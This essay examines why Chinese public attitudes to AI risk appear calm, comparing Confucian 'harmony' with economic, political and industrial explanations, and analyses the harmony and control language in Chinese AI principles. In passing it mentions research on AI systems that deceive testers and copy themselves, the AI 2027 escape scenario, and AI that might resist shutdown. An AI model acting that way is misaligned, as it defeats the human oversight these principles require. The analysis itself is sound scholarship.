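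They describe two conflicts, one of which is between stability and innovation. China's 2017 national AI plan calls for "disruptive" breakthroughs but also describes AI as a means of social control, and technologies that transform an economy tend to upset society too. They read "harmony" in the principles as a balance between stability and innovation that the government sets.

The other conflict is between the promise to serve humanity and the government's use of AI, above all to profile and detain Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region. Hine and Floridi argue that either "humanity" in these texts means people who support the Party, or their writers assume that all humans share one set of values. Either way, the terms are vague enough for the Party to define human wellbeing and then say that AI promotes it.

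This is a strong argument about how the government can use the principles, but a weaker one about what the drafters believed. The scientists who worked on them do not control policing in Xinjiang, and people can sincerely support a principle that their government violates. One supporting point is also weak. Hine and Floridi note that the second character of hexie, 谐, combines elements for "speech" and "all", and take this to imply that everyone's expressed opinions should agree. But the "all" element is there at least partly for its sound, and few readers break words down this way.

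Hine and Floridi's comparison of policy plans is better evidence that Chinese officials repeat approved wording. They used software to match 28 provincial and city AI plans against a national action plan and found more than 400 substantial overlaps. Much of the overlap was boilerplate, including ideological statements, but two plans copied an entire section on medical research. They suspect that some local governments were mainly showing loyalty. Officials who copy passages on medical research may well copy references to "harmony" too.

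The official sense of harmony doesn't lead to calm about AI catastrophe either. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on China and AI, describes the Party's view that society is naturally unstable and that the state must manage it to prevent chaos (luan 乱). An official who thinks this way will worry about chatbots that spread rumours and about a million drivers losing their jobs at once. He may never have thought about human extinction, but if he did, it would worry him too, since losing control of AI would be an extreme form of chaos.

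### Who the texts were for

*Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) describes both sets of principles as joint efforts by government-affiliated research institutions, universities and leading companies. The drafters were therefore not simply propagandists, but they had good reasons to choose words the government liked.

They were also writing partly for foreigners. The Beijing Academy published its principles in English as well as Chinese, while Hine and Floridi found that many of the policy plans were available only in Chinese. Officials in Heilongjiang don't need a translation to look up their province's target for the AI industry. An English version helps reach foreign researchers, companies and governments, and in 2019 many organizations were publishing AI principles that they hoped the rest of the world would adopt. Bing Song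 has complained that the European Union openly set out to export its values in this way.

Chinese leaders had similar ambitions. In 2014 Xi Jinping, Hu's successor, called the core socialist values the soul of "cultural soft power", meaning a country's ability to get its way by being attractive. China Daily's *Core socialist values* (2017) opens its guide to the values with this remark. In his report to the Party congress of October 2017, Xi said that China was offering "Chinese wisdom" for solving the problems of mankind. Such phrases present China as a country that contributes ideas to the world rather than only accepting rules written in Washington or Brussels. "Harmony" suits this purpose well because it sounds distinctively Chinese and hardly anyone is against it.

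A later example is the position paper on AI ethics that China's foreign ministry addressed to all countries in 2022. Di Toro reports that the ministry spoke of a shared future for humankind and also said that governments should build ethical systems suited to their own national conditions. The second point makes it harder for foreigners to object to China's system.

Much of the writing supporting the harmony explanation, including Song's Noema essay and Cassauwers's article, is also for foreign readers. This may have made the contrast between China and the West sharper than it would be in a Chinese seminar. But the workshops behind Song's essay first produced a book in Chinese, so the idea was not developed only for foreigners.

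### Three replies

A word can be official language and still express a sincere belief. American politicians say "freedom" for political effect, and many Americans believe in freedom. Hine and Floridi themselves find that AI documents from the first Trump administration used "American values" as a vague rallying cry. Di Toro reads the Chinese documents as genuinely Confucian. She points out that a 2021 government code for AI puts harmony between humans and computers alongside self-reflection and self-discipline, which Confucians have always asked of a morally noble person. The Party also asks its members for self-discipline, so it is hard to tell whether the term is Confucian here. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* reports that in 2023 Yi Zeng, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, was still discussing whether humans and AI can coexist, and thought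 that humans were the main obstacle. He seems sincere, but that doesn't show what other Chinese people believe.

The Party also probably didn't pick the word at random. Leaders facing discontent want a slogan that people already like, so the choice is some evidence that the word had popular appeal. But it probably appealed in the everyday sense of the proverb about family harmony, and people who want harmony at home can still be afraid of AI.

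One reply is that official words can change what people think. Gow (2016), in *The Core Socialist Values of the Chinese Dream*, borrows from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who argued that rulers' ideas leave behind "common sense", beliefs so familiar that nobody thinks to question them. Gow argues that propaganda can have this effect even if the people who produce it are insincere. The Party has tried to make its values this familiar. Government guidelines from 2013, when people now about twenty were seven, said the core socialist values should become "a way of thinking for students", the Council on Foreign Relations reports, and officials in Sichuan province even put them into riddles.

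Twenty years of slogans may well have led some people to associate harmony with technology, and perhaps to feel calmer about it. The harmony explanation would then be partly right, but the cause would be a state campaign that began in 2004, and little beyond the vocabulary would come from Confucius. Repetition can also backfire, as it did when Chinese internet users adopted "river crab", which sounds like "harmony" in Mandarin, to mock censorship.

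### What each account predicts

The two accounts can be hard to tell apart in an official document, but they lead to different expectations elsewhere.

| Where to look | If "harmony" is official framing | If it expresses popular belief |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the word over time | It rises and falls with Party campaigns | It changes slowly |
| Private or unofficial talk about AI risk | It is rare or sarcastic | It is common, and people give it as a reason not to worry |
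| Texts for foreigners compared with texts for officials | It is more common in texts for foreigners | It is about equally common in both |
| Taiwan, which has the same classics but not the Party | It is rare in talk about AI | It is about as common as on the mainland |

The jump in journal titles between 2003 and 2005 fits official framing very well, but the later history fits it less well. Di Toro notes that "harmony" is less frequent in Xi's more assertive language than it was in Hu's, yet the drafters of AI principles used it in 2019 and again in 2021. They were not just repeating the leader's latest phrase, although the word was still safe to use because it remained on the list of core values.

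The best evidence on unofficial talk comes from Mao and Shi-Kupfer, who searched WeChat and Zhihu for posts about AI ethics up to the end of 2020. The WeChat writers were mostly academics, journalists and people in the industry, while Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had more ordinary users. After discarding irrelevant posts, they had 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu answers. They sorted most of the hopes into three themes and the concerns into nine. None of these themes is called harmony. The nearest is the hope that humans and AI will complement each other, which appeared in 2% of the WeChat articles and 11.3% of the Zhihu posts. It usually meant that machines would do the repetitive work and people the creative work.

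This is suggestive, but Mao and Shi-Kupfer were not counting uses of the word "harmony", and it does appear. In 2020, one Zhihu user asked how people could achieve a future in which humans and AI live in harmony. The reply they quote recommends an open mind, constant learning and some programming, then cites Sun Tzu's *Art of War* on knowing yourself and your enemy. The writer apparently saw no conflict between seeking harmony with AI and studying it as a general would study an enemy.

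Mao and Shi-Kupfer did find traces of Chinese tradition in Zhihu users' advice. Users most often recommended that people improve themselves and adapt, and one defended this with what the researchers identified as a Daoist belief in eternal change. This supports Song's point about accepting change better than it supports any claim about Confucian harmony.

Later evidence also suggests that officials and ordinary users talk about AI differently. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang (2025) studied 20,037 posts on the microblogging site Weibo from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutional accounts promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users were more often satirical, outraged or anxious about issues such as plagiarism and misinformation. Posts that raised existential concerns or concerns about justice drew up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with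 policy. Because that figure combines the two kinds of concern, it can't show how many people were thinking about extinction.

People write on Weibo and WeChat knowing that censors may read their posts. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite earlier research which found that social media posts about AI mostly followed the state media's emphasis on economic benefits. Users may mention harmony because it is an official slogan, or leave out danger because they are being careful. Conversations among friends would be much better evidence of what they think, but even if the word "harmony" were missing from those too, that would not show that Chinese people are frightened of AI.

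## The case for economic experience and political control

If "harmony" is mostly an official word, something else has to explain why Chinese people seem so calm about AI. In 2026 several writers, some of whom grew up in China, offered explanations that don't involve Confucius and don't all account for the same thing. They argue that technology has improved people's lives, that people learned to adapt during the mass layoffs of the 1990s, that the government keeps critics quiet, or that the AI industry is busy with other things.

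### Fear, expression and attention

Three people who work at a hospital in Chengdu could each have a different reason for never having spoken publicly about AI catastrophe. The surgeon has heard the argument that AI could escape human control and finds it unconvincing. The nurse has heard it too and sometimes lies awake worrying about it, but AI is a national priority and she doesn't want to be known for gloomy posts. The receptionist has never come across the argument. She uses a chatbot to plan meals, and she worries about her mortgage.

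A foreign journalist looking for worried people would miss all three, but only the surgeon is quiet because of low fear. The nurse keeps her fear to herself, and the receptionist pays little attention to the subject. If news got out that an AI system had done something alarming, the receptionist might be frightened within days, the nurse might start talking if she saw other people doing so, and the surgeon would want to know whether the argument had got any better.

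The harmony explanation covers, at most, people like the surgeon, so it explains little if most Chinese people are more like the nurse or the receptionist. The nurse's silence can also be why the receptionist is sincerely unafraid, since the receptionist never hears the argument.

### Technology that made life better

The simplest explanation is that Chinese people like AI because it is useful and costs them very little. In *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026), Vivian Wang cites a KPMG survey in which 69% of Chinese respondents but only 35% of Americans said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. She looks for the reasons in daily life. Driverless taxis run in more than a dozen Chinese cities, medical chatbots help people avoid hospital queues, and assistants in map apps suggest where to eat. Most of the leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away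 money and luxury cars to get people to download their apps. Dangers such as unemployment still feel remote.

Vivian Wang opens with the example of Seedance 2.0, a video generator made by the Chinese company ByteDance. American film-makers and writers said their jobs were fast becoming obsolete. In China, the director Jia Zhangke used Seedance to make a short film in which he discusses cinema with an AI version of himself.

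This economic experience also has a longer history. Vivian Wang quotes the technology writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked for five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time. The grandmother now has an online shopping addiction, and delivery drones fly above her flat. Afra Wang writes that after a life like that, AI looks like one more turn of "a wheel that has only ever spun forward".

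Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gives similar reasons. Its *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) credits practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change, and does not mention harmony or Confucius. The item is only a few lines long, so the omission is weak evidence, but Xinhua would have no obvious reason to leave out a flattering cultural explanation if its editors thought it was the answer.

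This account explains low fear of AI, especially of its ordinary harms. Thirty years of better phones and faster trains are not evidence that people could control a system far more capable than themselves. That experience might still make people feel that things will work out, but nobody quoted in the article makes that connection.

The account also explains the past better than the present. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, traces the difference between young people in the two countries to their economic outlooks and job prospects. But openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism*, an essay based partly on a 2026 visit to southern China, describes stagnant salaries, collapsing property prices and a job market in worse shape than America's. A December 2025 article in Index on Censorship reports that the social mobility of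 the early reform years has given way to a rigid new class structure. If rising living standards made Chinese people calm about AI, they should now be getting less calm, and those in their early twenties should be the least calm.

A defender could reply that people judge new technology against what their families remember. Successful middle-aged entrepreneurs told openDemocracy's writer that they ate meat once a year as children and earned ten dollars a month as graduates. According to the essay, their greatest fear about AI is that China could fall back into poverty and chaos by adopting it too slowly or too fast. Chinese schoolchildren also learn that backward countries get beaten, with the Opium Wars as the main example. People raised on that lesson may well fear missing a technology rather than the technology itself.

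The experience account and the harmony explanation could both be true, but researchers could compare regions to see which matters more. If experience matters more, people in the Pearl River Delta in the south, which grew rich on factories and electronics, should be calmer about AI than people in the north-eastern rust belt. If Confucian culture matters more, the two regions should be about equally calm, and Shandong, the home province of Confucius, might be the calmest place in China. Researchers could also compare countries, but Japan and South Korea are poor tests because they have both a Confucian heritage and the memory of rapid growth. India and Indonesia would be better tests because they have grown quickly without a Confucian past. Equally high optimism there would favour the experience account.

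### The layoffs of the 1990s

In *Boarding China's Last Bus*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Zilan Qian argues that much of what foreigners call Chinese enthusiasm for AI is fear. Qian argues that people learned this kind of fear when the state restructured its industries in the 1990s.

The official slogan was "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999 more than 24 million people had lost jobs in the state sector. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, about half of the 300,000 industrial workers were out of work. They lost more than their wages, because state employers also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare, and even organized dates for single workers. The government set up re-employment centres and offered tax breaks and small loans, but there was too little money and some of it never arrived, including the subsidies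 for 556 workers, which one official embezzled.

In the same years, the economy of the Pearl River Delta grew almost eightfold. Because some people were getting rich quickly, others could easily conclude that those who stayed poor were lazy or unskilled, and many of the unemployed came to believe it too. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting outlook a "last bus" mentality, the belief that people must join whatever is new right away because they won't get another chance.

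Qian lists the trends people have rushed to join since then. Around 2000, tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to scream English phrases together. In the late 2010s the trend was coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for rudimentary AI courses, and in 2026 retirees and housewives queued outside technology companies so that engineers could install the AI agent OpenClaw on their phones. People ignored several government warnings about OpenClaw's security. This behaviour doesn't suggest a public that is serene or that simply follows the state's lead.

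On this account, people feel fear and express it by signing up for a course, which a survey can easily record as optimism. Someone who agrees that AI does more good than harm may love it, or may see it as one economist in Qian's essay sees the layoffs, as major surgery that the patient needed in order to survive. Qian argues that the usual survey questions can't distinguish between these attitudes. In one survey she cites, 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI, while 49% thought it would replace jobs.

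The layoffs could explain the advice on Zhihu to improve oneself and adapt just as well as Bing Song's point about accepting change does. If Qian is right, the advice should be most common in families that went through the 1990s on the mainland and rarer in Taiwan, where people inherited the same classics. It should also sound anxious, because a last bus has too few seats, whereas harmony as Song describes it has room for newcomers.

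One difficulty is that other countries have lost their heavy industry without becoming keen on new technology. A Chinese scholar quoted by Qian compares Tiexi with the American Midwest and the German Ruhr, and few people would describe the Midwest as excited about AI. Qian answers that Americans who want to regulate or pause AI believe they can still steer the change, while Chinese workers in the 1990s had no such option. That seems right, but it makes politics a large part of her explanation, since people learned to adapt because they had no way to resist the layoffs.

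The other difficulty is that the last bus is about jobs and status, so it doesn't answer Old North Whale Review's question about fears deeper than unemployment. Perhaps people who think technological change is unstoppable are resigned to it and so give little thought to where it ends. This is a plausible extension of Qian's argument, but she does not make it and her evidence doesn't test it.

Some people did resist. According to openDemocracy, taxi drivers in Wuhan protested in 2024 against Baidu's driverless taxis, but the rollout continued. Their letter, which spread widely online, warned that extinction was near, meaning the extinction of street-hailed taxis.

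### Censorship and missing organizations

Human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) attributes the lack of public resistance to AI in China to "control, not consent". Her essay, *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, appeared in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. She argues that outsiders should not take Chinese acceptance of AI at face value, because the government censors critics and has dismantled the organizations that might have amplified them.

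Her examples of censorship include articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", and that warned of worse work in the creative industries. Her main example of a punished critic is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University. Lao criticized facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019, and more recently warned that mass data collection and a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her.

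Smaller gestures can also get people into trouble. During Halloween in Shanghai in 2023, witnesses saw police questioning a man dressed as a surveillance camera, and the public never found out what happened to him. The next year the city restricted the festivities to designated venues and issued warnings beforehand. Vivian Wang adds that censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s.

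China's lack of independent organizations may matter more than its censorship of online posts. In the United States, trade unions bargain over automation, environmental groups fight data centres, and parents sue companies whose chatbots they blame for their children's suicides. Yaqiu Wang writes that since Xi Jinping took power in 2012, the Chinese government has crushed independent campaign groups, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. A Chinese worker can still complain online that software took her job, but she can't join an independent union that will take up the complaint, and others with the same complaint may never find her.

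These factors explain why people in China express little fear of AI. The control and harmony explanations lead to different predictions about people who leave. Chinese people who move to Toronto take their upbringing with them, so if the harmony explanation is right, they should stay calm about AI. If the control explanation is right, some should begin to voice worries they already had. Researchers could test this without the Chinese government's permission, though the test would be imperfect because emigrants are not typical of the Chinese population and will also hear new arguments about AI in Toronto.

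Yaqiu Wang concedes that the government does not suppress all criticism. People can discuss job losses and fraud, especially if they present the subject as a matter of responsible governance. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not legally fire an employee because AI had taken over his job, and the public discussed the case widely. Other reports suggest that the concession should be larger:

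- ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026) reports on workers who worry that AI will take their jobs.
- Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* finds academics, engineers and media commentators questioning the national push for AI, and the Party leadership increasingly taking their concerns into account.
- Farquharson (2026), in *China’s AI Jobs Problem*, describes Chinese economists who warn that AI could deepen the country's economic imbalances. In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be prudent about how fast they bring AI into labour-intensive industries.

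A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) mentions quieter forms of backlash, such as hashtags that make fun of chatbots' mistakes.

Yaqiu Wang's argument has a more serious weakness as an explanation of attitudes to AI *catastrophe*. Her cases involve surveillance, foreign software, the quality of creative work and the state's own policies. None involves anyone getting into trouble for saying that AI might wipe out humanity. That opinion may be fairly safe to express, since Xi himself has warned that AI must not get out of control. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a visit in July 2026, reports that the Beijing organization Concordia AI openly publishes safety scores for 47 advanced models in Chinese and English, covering risks that include loss of control. Unlike objecting to cameras in the subway, fearing a runaway machine may not amount to criticizing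 the government. But demanding that China stop building such machines would contradict national policy, and might be less safe.

Censorship also explains the optimism in surveys poorly, because censors can delete posts but don't control the answers to anonymous questionnaires. Censorship alone could explain the optimism only if many respondents hid their views even when nobody should be able to trace their answers, and Yaqiu Wang offers no evidence that they do. This is possible, since respondents may doubt that a survey is really anonymous and lose nothing by praising a national priority. But whether AI products are useful is a much less sensitive question than whether the Party should stay in power.

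Researchers can check for this kind of caution with a list experiment. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I am afraid that AI will escape human control". The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has to admit to it. If that share were much higher than the share who admit the fear when asked directly, the result would strongly support the control account.

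Political control can also make people sincerely calm. A commuter who never saw the deleted posts about crashes sincerely trusts self-driving cars, but is badly informed. The state also supplies good news. Linda Zhang (2026), in *Spring Festival Gala Centers High-Tech Again*, notes that the New Year television gala featured humanoid robots and comic sketches in which technology helps to solve social problems. Some people trust AI because the government controls it. Parents told Vivian Wang that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow anything harmful. Their low level of fear is real, and it rests on the trust in institutions that Jan Krikke described, not on harmony.

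### An industry with other things to think about

In the United States, many of the loudest warnings about AI catastrophe came from people who were building AI or had helped to found the field. Chinese researchers and executives talk about it much less, at least to visitors. In *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, says that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that Chinese leaders and companies are convinced that AI will transform the economy, and want it in factories, schools, hospitals and government offices, but few of them plan around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any mental task a person can.

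In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan attributes this to circumstances. American export controls and smaller budgets leave Chinese companies short of advanced chips, so they try to get more out of the chips they have. Government programmes such as "AI Plus" reward them for putting AI into existing industries. China also has a huge manufacturing sector and a ready supply of parts for robots. These conditions give companies much more reason to build cheap models for practical uses, such as running a warehouse, than to discuss superintelligence.

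When China drew up its AI strategy in the late 2010s, its leaders already mostly understood AI through particular uses such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington. It is hard to see how speech recognition could cause a global catastrophe.

This is an explanation for low attention, but Chan sets out to explain industrial strategy, so applying it to public feeling is an inference. The inference is reasonable, since people mostly learn what AI is from the products they use and from what the makers say about them. Chan also names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions who do talk about AGI.

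Afra Wang visited almost every major Chinese AI lab in April 2026 with a group of mostly Western writers and researchers. In *Mandate of AI* (2026), she suggests that trying to catch up also leaves little room for grand questions. Hardly anyone she met thought their lab was close to matching Silicon Valley. The researchers used Anthropic's model Claude through unofficial channels, and people online were poring over the 245-page description of a newer Anthropic model they couldn't access. Engineers who expect another lab to build the most powerful AI first may not see worrying about it as their job.

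But Afra Wang's main explanation is political. One of her companions observed that far fewer Chinese than American researchers hold developed opinions about AI's economic effects or long-term risks. She agrees, but calls it "culturally essentialist" to attribute this to a Chinese engineering temperament. She sees an unspoken social contract under which companies build the technology, and questions about jobs, inequality and the meaning of human life belong to the state and the academic institutions it funds. When the visitors asked researchers about their goals, several showed what she calls "the wisdom of what not to say" and gave nearly the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace them.

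That phrase describes people saying little. The social contract could also lead them to pay little attention, because people seldom think hard about questions that are someone else's job. Visitors on a nine-day tour can't tell the two apart, especially when their hosts know that foreign guests will write about what they hear. A professor who has published extensively on AI safety gave the host of The Cognitive Revolution a similar impression. He said his colleagues had not read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario in which AI escapes human control, and called it "too political". He also said they didn't compare estimates of the chance of doom over lunch, and wondered whether Americans really did that.

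The same episode points to China's lack of an independent charitable sector comparable to the West's. Western research on AI catastrophe began largely in small charities, where a few eccentric people persuaded a wealthy donor to fund work that universities thought strange. Without such a sector, the work in China happens in universities, among people with careers to protect. Yaqiu Wang's argument about missing unions extends to charities. A country without independent groups may have fewer people complaining about AI, and probably also fewer people coming up with new reasons to worry about it.

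### Whether harmony could still play a part

Low attention and Confucian calm are compatible in principle. People who have hardly thought about AI catastrophe may find it less frightening once they do, because of how they grew up. But their present calm would then not be evidence for the harmony explanation.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that discussion of AI safety in China had changed significantly in about two years. For most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists and officials shared Western concerns about extreme risks, but by August 2024 evidence was mounting that they did. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI went from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Confucian culture did not change much between 2022 and 2024. It might keep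 concern lower than it would otherwise be, but it can't explain a change that fast, whereas the arrival of ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals easily can.

The podcast's host looked for Confucian influence among the people who work on AI safety. He had visited the Temple of Confucius in Beijing, and he repeatedly asked whether anyone was trying to give an AI a character rooted in the Confucian tradition. He found nobody. One professor answered that his generation probably knew traditional philosophy less well than any other in Chinese history, because they were all engineers. Roger Ames would say that people can absorb a tradition without studying it, and perhaps these engineers have. If so, they still wrote papers on how AI systems deceive their testers and copy themselves. Researchers can write such papers without being frightened, however, and they don't represent the public.

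## What Chinese AI principles say about harmony and risk

Few people who build AI in China seem to think much about Confucius, but Chinese scientists and officials have put the word "harmony" into several sets of AI principles. It means harmony between people and machines in the National Governance Principles, but cooperation among organizations and countries in the Beijing AI Principles, which came out three weeks earlier. Foreign readers will probably assume the first meaning in both. The drafters of both documents also wanted AI to stay controllable, and the main official texts since 2023 have kept that goal while mostly leaving out harmony.

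### "Harmony and Cooperation" in the Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* contains seven principles on research and development, three on use and five on governance. The word "harmony" appears only once in the English version, in the title of the twelfth principle, "Harmony and Cooperation". That principle calls for cooperation across disciplines, sectors, organizations and regions. It also calls on people to "avoid malicious AI race", share what they learn about governing AI, and "jointly cope with the impact of AI".

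All the parties in the twelfth principle are human. A traffic authority in Shanghai would be following it if it shared its records of self-driving accidents with one in Berlin, but a lonely man who befriended a chatbot would not. The paragraph mentions AI only as something whose impact people have to cope with, which is not how people usually describe a partner they welcome.

The clause has this narrow meaning in Chinese too. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp worked from the Chinese version soon after its release and also took the clause to be about cooperation between fields and organizations. Apart from some mistranslations, the blogger found no significant difference between the Chinese and English versions.

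The clause about a race expresses a worry many Western researchers share, that companies or countries hurrying to be first will skip the safety work. Harmony is supposed to prevent this. The twelfth principle is therefore closer to the archivist Bo, who praised harmony because he thought the dynasty was about to fall, than to Bing Song's account of why Chinese people don't panic. The drafters may only have meant that everyone should get along, since they don't ask anybody to object to anything. A generous reader could still compare the long list of disciplines and regions to Yan Ying's stew, because each would bring something the others lack.

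The principles do encourage "Human-AI coordination" and new kinds of work that make the most of human strengths, under the heading "Optimizing Employment". They also advise caution there about promoting uses of AI that could have a huge effect on jobs. This is advice about the workplace, and people can follow it without having any view about superintelligence.

Two other principles deal with danger more directly. Under "Control Risks", the drafters ask developers to keep making AI systems more reliable and controllable. Under the last principle, "Long-term Planning", they encourage continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and ask for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

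The drafters don't specify those risks or mention extinction or a permanent loss of control, so the last principle doesn't prove that they feared an AI catastrophe. But they would have had little reason to ask for the research if they had considered superintelligence impossible or been sure that it would be friendly. In May 2019, at least some leading Chinese scientists were less dismissive of superintelligence than the philosophers Song describes.

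Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) covers the principles on human values, privacy, diversity and jobs, but not the one on superintelligence, so newspaper readers may not have noticed it. This is only one report, but it fits the suggestion that many Chinese people are calm about AI catastrophe because they rarely hear about it.

### What "optimizing symbiosis" means

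At the end of the twelfth principle, the drafters say they want people to cope with AI's impact using the philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis", which they don't explain. Symbiosis (gongsheng 共生) means living together to mutual benefit, so the phrase could easily describe people and machines. If it does, the Beijing AI Principles give some support to the idea of AI as a partner after all.

Yi Zeng, the lead drafter, has used the phrase both ways. When the academy released the principles, Zeng told Xinhua that he anticipated cooperation among "different organizations, institutions, and countries to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis". Here the harmony is among the groups cooperating on AI, rather than between humans and machines.

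By the following year he had a wider meaning in mind. In a set of slides from 2020, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng equates harmony with optimizing symbiosis and traces it to Confucian harmony. He lists harmony among self, family and governments, then among races and countries, and finally between humans and AI. But another slide is a diagram of how countries should govern AI together. They look for views they share, extend them, and reduce or control their differences, and the result is again "optimizing symbiosis". (Reducing differences sounds more like Yan Ying's idea of sameness than his idea of harmony, although Zeng also includes the slogan "Be in Harmony, yet be different!")

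One slide pairs an old Chinese phrase about pulling together, from the Book of Documents, with the caption "Being on Noah's ark for a shared future". Noah built the ark to survive a flood that killed nearly everyone else, so the caption suggests that the man who used it sees some danger.

Zeng probably had the wider meaning in mind in 2019 too, since Danit Gal was already describing his separate principles for harmony between humans and AI that year. But the wording of the clause fits the narrower meaning better, because the people who share the philosophy are the ones doing the coping. There is also no obvious reason to attribute the wider meaning to the other signatories. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance whose members include Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed the fifteen principles, but not the lead drafter's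 later slides. The phrase is therefore fairly good evidence of Zeng's hopes but weak evidence of what anyone at Tencent believed.

Even on the wider reading, the phrase doesn't imply that humans and machines will coexist peacefully. If that were certain, nobody would need to optimize the relationship. Zeng was recommending a goal, and a person can recommend peaceful coexistence because they fear the alternative.

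### "Human-machine harmony" in the national principles

The National Governance Principles, released on June 17, 2019, offer more support for the harmony explanation. The committee that wrote them was closer to the government than Zeng's academy was. According to the introduction to the Chinese text, the office responsible for carrying out the national AI plan set up the committee.

The first of the eight principles is titled *hexie youhao* (和谐友好), or "harmony and friendliness". It includes the phrase *cujin renji hexie* (促进人机和谐), which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives as "promote human-machine harmony". This harmony includes machines, unlike the harmony in Beijing's twelfth principle.

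The committee doesn't define human-machine harmony, but the surrounding phrases give some idea of what it wanted. AI development should increase human wellbeing, conform to human values and ethics, and serve the progress of human civilization. In Chenyang Li's example of the saver and the spender, both partners changed. Here developers change the machine until it suits people, and nobody expects people to accept correction from it or give it what it is due, so even an ordinary machine such as a well-designed lift would count as being in harmony with its users.

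The official English version makes the direction of the friendliness even clearer. The National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) translates the same four characters as "Harmony and Human-friendly". The friendliness in the Chinese title could go both ways, but the English title specifies that AI is friendly to humans.

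The fifth principle is *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "safe and controllable". *Anquan* covers both safety and security, so DigiChina prints both words. Under this principle, the committee asks for AI systems that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust, and whose safety they can assess and manage. The Chinese text of the principles uses *kekong* (controllable) three times and *hexie* (harmony) twice. Word counts are a crude measure, but the document as a whole does not replace control with harmony.

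State media also highlighted control. China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019) reports that experts expected the principles to promote the "safe, controllable and responsible use" of AI. If the newspaper's editors had considered harmony the distinctively Chinese part, they might have led with it instead.

The national committee was vaguer about long-term danger than the drafters in Beijing. In its last principle, it asks for continuing research on the potential risks of "more advanced" AI (更高级人工智能), so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. It doesn't use the terms "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Perhaps the committee thought them too speculative for a government document, or just preferred a broad term.

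### Harmony and the off switch

In September 2021, the same committee issued a longer set of ethical norms, with 25 articles. The third is the most useful for testing the harmony explanation because it mentions both harmony and control. In it, the committee first asks people to promote "human-computer harmony and friendliness". A few sentences later, it says that humans are entitled to make the decisions, to refuse an AI service or withdraw from it at any time, and to stop an AI system whenever they like. It ends the passage by requiring people to ensure that AI is "always under human control". The quotations are from *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

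So the committee saw no conflict between living in harmony with machines and being able to switch them off. In this kind of harmony, only one party can switch off the other. If a duke had that power over his minister, Li would call it domination. The committee presumably didn't think of AI as the kind of thing that could suffer domination, which suggests it didn't think of AI as a partner either.

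Two English translations of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) differ in two places. CSET's translation gives people the right to "terminate" an AI system. The other, from the website that hosts the English version of the Beijing AI Principles, gives them the right to "suspend" it, which is closer to the Chinese *zhongzhi* (中止), to break off. The second translation also requires "meaningful human control", but the word "meaningful" isn't in the Chinese, which is plainer and, if anything, stricter. The translator may have added it to sound familiar to foreigners, since the phrase is common in international debates about autonomous weapons.

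A right to stop a machine also doesn't guarantee the ability to stop it. The committee asks suppliers to prepare for emergencies and be ready to help others intervene in their systems, but it describes no method that would work on a system that resisted being stopped. CSET notes that the document contains no means of enforcement and no punishments.

In one line of the norms, the committee asks people to understand ethical issues objectively and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks (不低估不夸大). This would be sensible advice in any country. Because the Chinese government decides what counts as an exaggeration, the advice may also make a careful professor more reluctant to write about extinction.

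| Text | Who should be in harmony with whom | What the drafters ask for on control |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles (May 2019) | Disciplines, organizations and regions with one another | More controllable systems, and research on the risks of superintelligence |
| National Governance Principles (June 2019) | People with machines, mainly by adapting the machines | Safe and controllable AI, and research on the risks of more advanced AI |
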